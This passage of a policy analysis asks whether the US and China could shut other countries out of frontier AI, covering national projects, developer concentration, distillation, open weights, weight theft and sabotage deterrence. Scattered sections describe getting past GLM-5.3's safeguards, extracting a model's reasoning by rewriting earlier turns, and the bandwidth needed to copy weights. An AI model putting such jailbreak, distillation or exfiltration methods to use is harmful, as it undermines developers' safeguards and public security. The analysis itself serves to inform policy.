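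This strategy costs the least and would be useful in almost any future short of catastrophe. A hospital that has learned to work with AI, for example, can switch to a different model. But the strategy does not secure a country's access to models. Leicht and Ball list durable access to foreign models as an open question. Their paper came out four months before the ban on Fable 5, which showed how quickly access can disappear. If the leaders did shut everyone else out of superintelligence, a country that had followed this advice would be very skilled at using AI but would have only older models to use.

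### Mistral and the Gulf

Mistral is the closest thing middle powers have to a frontier developer. It did not need special American permission to train Large 4, because France can import advanced chips freely. Now that the model's weights are published, no government can withdraw them.

Mistral's next models are less assured. Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia processors, and Leicht's project would need 750 times as many. If Washington banned further chip sales, Mistral could keep running Large 4 and training models of about that size for as long as its processors lasted. But if the leading developers doubled their computing power every year, Mistral's computing power relative to theirs would fall to a sixteenth of its present level in four years. Mistral does have a useful ally in ASML, which became its largest shareholder in 2025.

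The Gulf states have money, energy and plans for enormous data centres, but the US government decides which chips go into them. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size it would use about as much power as Leicht's whole project. G42, the Emirati company building it, had already sold its Chinese investments and begun removing Huawei equipment to win American trust. It still had to wait until November for permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for itself.

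In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht said the UAE was too weak to ask for guaranteed access to models in return, because persuading Washington to allow the chips at all was hard enough. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the UAE wants "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". After the ban on Anthropic's models, Sharaf said it was too early to tell what such decisions would mean for that goal.

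The UAE trains its own models, including the open-weight Falcon series, so it has some of the necessary expertise. But American companies are due to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and they would have to follow an American order to cut off local users. The UAE may soon host far more chips than Mistral, which has few but controls its data centres. Without American consent, however, the UAE couldn't use most of the chips it hosts to train a rival to Claude or GPT.

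## How many developers survive inside each country

Even if the United States and China shut out every other country, the world could end up with ten superintelligences instead of two, because each country has several companies at or near the frontier. Governments could reduce the number of companies for security reasons by merging them, taking them over or driving some out. Training costs could also rise until only one or two companies could afford them. A drop in the number of companies would support the forecast only if security policy caused it.

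### The case for a single national project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* brought the idea of a national project to wide attention in June 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, which MeriTalk reported was the top of its 32 recommendations. The original Manhattan Project was one secret programme under the US Army. The commission proposed a looser arrangement of multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so Congress could have followed the recommendation while funding five competing developers.

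Congress has not set up such a programme. The commission's latest report, published on November 18, 2026, contains 30 recommendations and focuses on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, use interviews with more than 100 specialists to make a more detailed case for a national project. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, an American breakthrough might help China's armed forces before it helped America's. They also toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site. The site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months.

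A single project would be easier to protect from theft. Suppose spies have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one developer. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single developer. The single developer's risk would probably be lower still, because the government could concentrate its best security staff there.

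The risk of sabotage is a reason to have several developers. If saboteurs had a 10 per cent chance of stopping any one developer, including a single national project, they would have only one chance in 100,000 of stopping all five companies if each attempt were independent. The true chance would be higher, because companies share suppliers. Harris and Harris note that one Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor and manage servers. They also expect China to notice a national project from its energy use and try to disrupt it, so the risk of sabotage matters to their own plan.

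Their plan would leave much of the work to private companies. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project rather than run it, because most of the specialists they asked thought the government would be bad at running it day to day. The government also couldn't easily pay for it. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. So investors would provide much of the money and share the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight.

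Harris and Harris want to concentrate that investment in a single project, and they briefly discuss how to divide the revenue if laboratories merged. But they don't choose between nationalising the laboratories, hiring them as contractors and offering them incentives. A "national project" could therefore leave the United States with one developer or with several.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

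A government could also reduce the number of developers by ruining one that refused its terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how that might happen.

In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

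Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got different results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company more widely. The measures she blocked included orders for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

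On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel decision under a different law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

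On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

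The ban on unrelated business threatened Anthropic's survival much more than the loss of military customers. Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power, and both are military contractors. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic might have lost the data centres it needs to train and run its models. Despite the dispute, Anthropic still makes some of the strongest models.

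Hegseth wanted to use Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and doesn't seem to have wanted fewer developers. But a government that punishes disobedient suppliers could still end up with fewer of them, and those that remained would have more reason to obey.

### What governments gain from several developers

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold similar models. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer in the country, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms, force it to change them or do without a frontier model.

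*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, raises the same concern about any monopoly in AI, warning that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if one provider became "too big to fail". But having many developers would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. An official who fears both leaks and dependence on one company might therefore prefer a few developers to one or many.

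Competition also protects a country against backing the wrong technical approach. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few American companies build nearly identical models with the same blind spots. China's DeepSeek surprised those companies with cheaper models of similar quality. A single national project would make such surprises more likely if its managers chose one method and stopped funding the rest.

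Corrigan's example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T's monopoly profits paid for basic research that led to inventions such as lasers and solar cells. But the company kept its answering machine off the market because it feared the machine would hurt its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free, which raised later innovation outside telecommunications by 15 per cent. A national AI project might similarly make great discoveries but leave many unused.

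Some officials want more American developers because they worry about China. In a joint November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and lack a competitive domestic alternative. The committee compared this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks, and recommended that the country "Build the American Alternative".

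Amazon released such a model, Ergo, on December 1. It has open weights, and Amazon presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85 per cent. Raschka puts Ergo about six months behind the best closed models.

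Ergo shows that a rich company can still get close to the frontier, but not that a start-up can. Amazon owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and Corrigan already counted it among the six main American developers in 2025.

### No merger in either country

Neither government has merged its leading developers into one project, but Washington has moved closer to the companies in other ways. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give the US government a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Trump had already praised the idea of a "partnership" with the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders, usually a fierce opponent, also favoured partial public ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When Trump was asked in the autumn about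 stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A small stake in every company would give the government a share of the profits without reducing the number of developers. Some oppose even this much involvement. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or public ownership, always with the same justifications.

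In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). "Super intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may give security more weight in AI policy, but the AI companies remain separate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they signed a safety accord with Trump in September as separate companies.

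In China, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still release competing models. When the government introduced its export rules in October, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered separately. The House Homeland Security Committee says state policy and capital support China's open models, but the state can use that support to keep several companies in business as easily as to merge them.

China would gain more from a merger than the United States would. If five American companies equally shared the 75 per cent of the world's computing power that Segal attributes to the United States, each would have 15 per cent, and a single Chinese project could match any one of them by using all of China's chips, which also make up 15 per cent. In practice the project would have less, because many of those chips serve customers. The United States could restore its fivefold advantage by merging its own companies,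 so it would have a much stronger reason to do so if China merged its developers.

### How rising costs could remove developers

The number of developers could also fall if governments did nothing. A developer has to pay for research and training before it sells anything, and this cost is roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. If equal companies share a market, the largest number that can cover their costs is

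n = m × R / F

Here R is the total yearly revenue from frontier models, m is the share left after paying to serve customers, and F is each developer's yearly fixed cost.

According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Suppose that R is $200 billion, to allow for other developers and growth since then, and that half of it remains after the cost of serving customers.

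Developers don't publish their full training costs, but *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024. If that doubled every year, it would reach $20 billion in 2026, and the market could then support 0.5 × 200 / 20, or five developers.

Now suppose that revenue doubles every year but fixed costs triple. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

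| Year | Revenue | Left after serving customers | Fixed cost per developer | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 2027 | 400 | 200 | 60 | 3 |
| 2028 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 2 |
| 2029 | 1,600 | 800 | 540 | 1 |

Revenue grows eightfold, but four of the five developers disappear even without a government order. If fixed costs only doubled each year, all five would survive.

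Real companies can survive longer than the table suggests. Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for AI with profits from other businesses, and investors will cover a start-up's losses if they expect it to win later. Companies can also stay in business without building the most advanced models. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors for about two months, which would cost roughly $23 million at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. That excludes staff and failed experiments, but it is far less than $20 billion.

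Starting a new frontier developer costs much more than keeping an existing one going. Leicht's budget for a middle-power project is about $125 billion a year, partly because the project has to build its data centres from nothing. Rising costs may therefore stop new companies from entering well before they force existing ones out.

Corrigan and CNAS both find strong commercial pressure towards concentration. Corrigan attributes it to the cost of ever-larger models and large technology companies' power over computing, data, models and distribution. CNAS finds meaningful concentration in both infrastructure and models, which could increase if suppliers and customers merge or invest in each other. But it considers the future of the model market very uncertain, because cheap models that are "good enough" might win much of it.

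Security rules can add to these costs. If new rules cost each developer $10 billion a year, fixed costs in 2026 would rise from $20 billion to $30 billion, and the market could support three developers instead of five. A government that wanted to keep all five could pay for the security itself, as Harris and Harris recommend.

### Telling the two causes apart

If the United States had only two frontier developers in 2029, how the others left the frontier would be better evidence of the cause than the number remaining.

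| What to look at | If costs were the cause | If security policy was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers left | Those with weak sales and no rich owner | Some that were making money but had lost officials' trust |
| Where their researchers and weights went | To whichever company paid most | To a government site or a company that officials chose |
| What happened when training got cheaper | New developers entered | Officials still kept new developers out |
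| How the government treated mergers | Competition authorities judged them as usual | Officials arranged them or waived the usual rules |

If the formula shows that revenue and costs would support five developers, but only two remain and both make enormous profits, something besides fixed costs is keeping competitors out. It could be government policy, or a cloud company refusing to rent chips to its competitors. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether a new company with enough money and chips could legally train a frontier model.

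By these tests, Anthropic's disappearance in 2026 would have been good evidence for the forecast if Amazon and Google had cut it off on the Pentagon's orders. Its sales were growing quickly and its models were among the best in the world, so rising training costs could not have explained the loss.

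## How AI capability spreads despite restrictions

A developer that loses access to the best chips or models drops out of the race only if it can't catch up. It can try to catch up by downloading open weights, training on a leader's outputs, learning or rediscovering the leader's methods, hiring people who know them, stealing the weights, or waiting until training gets cheaper. Open-weight models give the best public measure of how well these approaches work, because anyone can test them and see how long they took to match the leading models.

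### How far behind open models are

Raschka measured each open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days (about three months) earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier.

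The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. An average over several releases varies less. Epoch AI, using its own index, put that average at four months for the first part of 2026.

Most estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind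 in cybersecurity than overall. It judged the model similar to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity and to one from December 2025 overall.

Much of the disagreement about how far open models lag comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. AISI also found that open models were further behind on long tasks than on narrow ones. SemiAnalysis compares each generation of models on tests that were current at the time, because a test that has become easy for every model can hide a real gap.

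Unreleased models also make the gap harder to estimate. If Anthropic uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a competitor that appears three months behind is really six months behind, unless it has a better unreleased model too. The longer estimates of the gap probably better indicate who can automate AI research, because that work consists largely of long tasks that no public test covers.

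### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model gets all its capabilities and can remove its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude.

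The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others have found GLM-5.3 dangerous too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Anthropic's delay still had some value, because its trusted partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from criminals.

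A downloaded model is also a starting point for new ones. Graylin reports that Cursor, an American coding software company, presented a model as its own work when it had trained Kimi K2.5 further. But the download doesn't include the lessons Moonshot learned from failed experiments. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by continually training on their users' feedback, which a company doesn't see when others run its model themselves.

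A government can tell its own agencies and companies not to use a foreign model, but it can't recall weights that have already been published. Zhipu acknowledged that once GLM-5.3's weights were public, it could not control how people used or changed them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against one. A ban would have affected American users most, since a laboratory in Brazil could still have downloaded models from China. Only a model's publisher, or a government with authority over that publisher, can stop future releases.

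### Distillation

A company that wants to distil a closed model sends it millions of questions through many accounts and keeps the good answers. It trains its own model to produce similar ones. Suppose it collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and pays $25 per million tokens. The answers would cost $500,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

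The answers are most useful when they include the leading model's reasoning, because the copy can then learn how to work through a problem. But the company still needs a good model of its own to start from, and chips to train it. The copy improves mainly at the kinds of task the questions cover. It also comes after the original, because a company can't distil a model before getting access to it.

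In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and listed the American models that each had targeted, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply the data.

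China denies the accusation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. Graylin, an American, doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. He adds that nearly all developers distil their own and each other's models. American companies can distil Chinese open models unobserved because they can run them on their own machines.

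Chinese companies could have distilled American models on a huge scale and still have done most of the work themselves. Measuring how much they gained would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which outsiders can't do. The companies that complain loudest about distillation also have something to gain. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July Anthropic blamed distillation for the shrinking gap between American and Chinese AI and called for tighter export controls, which would hold back its competitors.

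So far the companies have done more to stop distillation than the government has. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the defences that Anthropic introduced in October. For example, Anthropic no longer lets users rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October the executive branch had neither issued a comprehensive policy on distillation nor put the accused companies on the Entity List. Companies on that list need a licence to receive American technology, and officials can refuse to grant one.

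Other measures remain proposals. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports Entity List sanctions and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill. The House report recommended that companies and the government share information about attempts, and that the United States penalize those responsible.

These measures would make distillation slower and more expensive, but would probably not end it. A developer can block an account that asks a million similar questions. It is much harder to stop a Chinese company from buying records of ordinary customers' conversations with Claude, which Martindale calls an elusive problem.

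### Methods and the people who know them

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid most of the reasoning from users. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek released R1, a similar model with open weights, 130 days after o1. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how to train R1, so other developers could use the method without repeating DeepSeek's experiments.

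Even when a developer keeps its methods secret, competitors learn from a release what is possible, and usually get some idea of which approaches to try. Chinese companies generally explain their methods in detail when they release a model, so one company's discovery soon helps the rest. Competitors still need data and computing power, however, and a method that works on a small model may take months to adapt to a large one.

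American companies now publish much less. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied Anthropic this autumn, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Governments could require such secrecy for some methods, but this would also slow their own researchers and couldn't stop anyone abroad from finding the same methods.

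An engineer who changes jobs can take knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. If a problem has ten plausible solutions and each costs $10 million to test, a new employee who knows the right one can save a laboratory up to $90 million. This knowledge goes out of date as methods change, and a laboratory without enough chips can make only limited use of it.

Governments have few good ways to stop AI researchers from moving between developers. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Washington could keep foreigners out of sensitive jobs, but American laboratories would then lose some of their best people. Graylin estimates that about half the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China.

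### Stolen weights

Theft is the only one of these channels that could let a follower catch up with the leader at once. The thief may get the model before its owner has released it, and can study its reasoning and distil it without anyone noticing. But the thief doesn't gain the skills or computing power to train the next model, so it will immediately start falling behind again unless it can develop the stolen one further.

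A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the owner limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than 18 days, and guards would have much longer to notice it. The slower connection could still carry some 200,000 words of answers a second to customers. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who could carry the model out on a disk.

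Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and notes that the full source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked. Both incidents happened at a company with strong reasons to keep secrets, though neither was a theft of weights. Governments can set security standards for developers, test them with mock attacks and help to pay for protection. Unlike controls on ordinary trade, these measures do not harm foreign customers, so they are one of the less damaging ways to preserve a lead.

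### Cheaper training

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI ability has fallen over time. Developers behind the frontier will therefore be able to match what leading systems could do earlier, just by waiting.

| Model | Released | Score on Epoch AI's index | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
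| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the computing power. It was also far better than GPT-4, with less than a third of GPT-4's computing power. These figures are uncertain, especially the one for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, and they exclude computing power used for experiments. If Moonshot used answers from American models, it needed less computing power partly because American developers had already used theirs to build those models.

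Running AI of a given capability also gets cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But cheaper training alone doesn't bring followers to the frontier, because the leaders can use the same savings to train better models.

Legal thresholds also become less effective as training takes less computation. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold that both the American Diffusion Rule and China's draft controls use to identify sensitive models. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many more developers, and would have to be lowered again as methods improved.

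### Why the same lag matters more as progress speeds up

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

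If a follower is *L* months behind and time horizons double every *D* months, the leader can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L / D)

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the leader can do tasks 2^(6 / 3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as a follower six months behind. When the leader can do a 27-hour task, a follower three months behind can do one of about 15 hours. A follower six months behind can do one of eight and a half hours, and a follower twelve months behind can do one of less than three hours.

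Progress used to be slower. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 6.5 months over its whole record and about every 4.3 months since 2023. The table shows how many times shorter a follower's time horizon is than the leader's at each doubling time. The last row is hypothetical.

| Time horizons double every | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
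|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 4.3 months | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

When the doubling time halves, a three-month lag leaves a follower as far behind in ability as a six-month lag did before. As long as the doubling time keeps falling, a follower has to keep shortening its lag to stop the gap in ability from growing. Mozilla's report estimated a lag of 4.4 months and calculated that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a factor of 2.3.

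Progress may speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing more of the research. METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. If the leader's own AI causes the acceleration, a longer time horizon also helps the leader build its next model, as in the model of runaway growth.

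Faster progress can make a lag more useful for beating rivals without making it more useful for stopping attacks. A terrorist or criminal who needs a specific ability gets it three months after the leader whether progress is fast or slow. Defenders have those three months to repair their software, and a tenfold improvement in the leader's newest model doesn't help them.

The calculation is more reliable as a comparison than as a measure of real work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative it tested, but that the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent,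 the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a follower's disadvantage in ordinary work will grow more slowly than the table suggests.

### What if governments cut off the supply?

A short lag is good evidence that followers can keep up under today's rules, but weaker evidence that they could under much stricter ones. Chinese developers may depend on American models for training data and on rented data centres for chips. Everyone else depends on a few companies that publish their models' weights. In a ranking that Mozilla reproduced in September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so if those few companies stopped publishing, outsiders would have much weaker models.

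Governments have some control over all of these. Washington could make American developers check every customer's identity, and it can already refuse licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Beijing could refuse to let its developers publish. In the earlier illustration, Moonshot's average lag rose from six months to nine if it lost its overseas chips. At the current doubling time, the leader's models could then handle tasks 5.7 times as long as Moonshot's could, up from 3.2 times. Just before each yearly release, when Moonshot would be 15 months behind, they could handle tasks about 18 times as long.

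The best explanation for why AI capability spreads despite restrictions is that followers can make the same discoveries themselves. DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model even though OpenAI had hidden its method and most of its model's reasoning. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a less clear example. It came close to the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within months, and Zhipu could hardly have distilled Mythos on a large scale because Anthropic never sold it to the public. But Zhipu could still have learned from other American models. Graylin cites tests in which the publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos in cybersecurity.

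China has enough researchers to make many of these discoveries without the outputs of American models. If distillation became impossible, Chinese developers would probably fall a few months further behind, then advance at the pace of their own research. Losing access to chips would set them back more, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work.

Independent discovery helps smaller countries much less. Mistral can train a good model on 4,000 chips, but it can't test nearly as many ideas as Anthropic or Alibaba. A Brazilian start-up with a few hundred chips depends almost completely on what others publish.

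The next year should show how much Chinese developers depend on American help. Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation in October, and existing overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must have licences by February 17. If both measures are strictly enforced and Chinese models are still three or four months behind at the end of 2027, their progress probably comes mostly from independent discovery. If the lag has grown to a year, Chinese developers were relying heavily on resources that Washington could cut off.

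## Whether the United States and China could settle with each other

The best Chinese model is about three months behind the best American one, so each superpower's most dangerous competitor is the other. If the United States has reason to deny any country a lead in AI, it has far more reason to deny it to China than to Brazil. The forecast therefore needs a reason why the two would stop short of crippling each other. The best-known explanation is that each could wreck the other's attempt to win.

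### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other because neither could survive the other's retaliation.

If the United States started a project to reach superintelligence well before anyone else, it would endanger China whether or not the Americans kept control of the system, because with control they might be able to dictate terms to China. Beijing would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and Washington would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither tries to win outright.

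Sabotage would start quietly and get more violent only if the quiet methods failed:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how the project works.
2. Hackers or employees under pressure secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres' cooling systems or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centres or power stations.
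5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the violent steps are probably unnecessary. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers might not realise that an enemy had caused a disappointing result. Protecting a project is much harder than damaging it. Nothing can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it.

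The two countries would have to work to maintain the standoff. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres. They also propose building data centres far from cities, making clear which acts would provoke which response, and using inspections to avoid attacks on sites that only serve ordinary customers.

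If deterrence worked like this, the stalemate would delay superintelligence, perhaps until the two countries could build it slowly and under each other's supervision. The forecast's outcome, in which two countries hold superintelligence, could come about only at that later stage.

Deterrence by sabotage fits well with the rest of the forecast, because it would restrain the two superpowers from attacking each other but leave them free to stop most other countries' projects. Either could sabotage a project in Brazil, for example, with little fear of reprisal. Russia is an exception because it has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers. It also has no hope of winning the race, which may give it more reason than China to sabotage the leading projects. A settlement between the United States and China might therefore need Russia's consent too.

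### Would China attack, and would Washington give way?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, is doubtful. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) divides the argument into three claims. It draws on critics at several research organisations and on a reply to them from Hendrycks and a colleague. For simplicity, the United States is assumed to be ahead and China to be the saboteur.

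Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Chinese spies will probably follow American progress closely, and that progress will probably be gradual enough for China to see the danger coming. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, and spies can report what a system does now much more easily than how it will change the balance of power.

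If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. Beijing couldn't rely on an American promise to leave it alone, because nobody could enforce the promise once the United States was dominant. But China would fear retaliation, and it might prefer to catch up by stealing the model. The United States could also expand its training runs little by little, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Vague limits can still deter, though. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but the risk makes it more careful.

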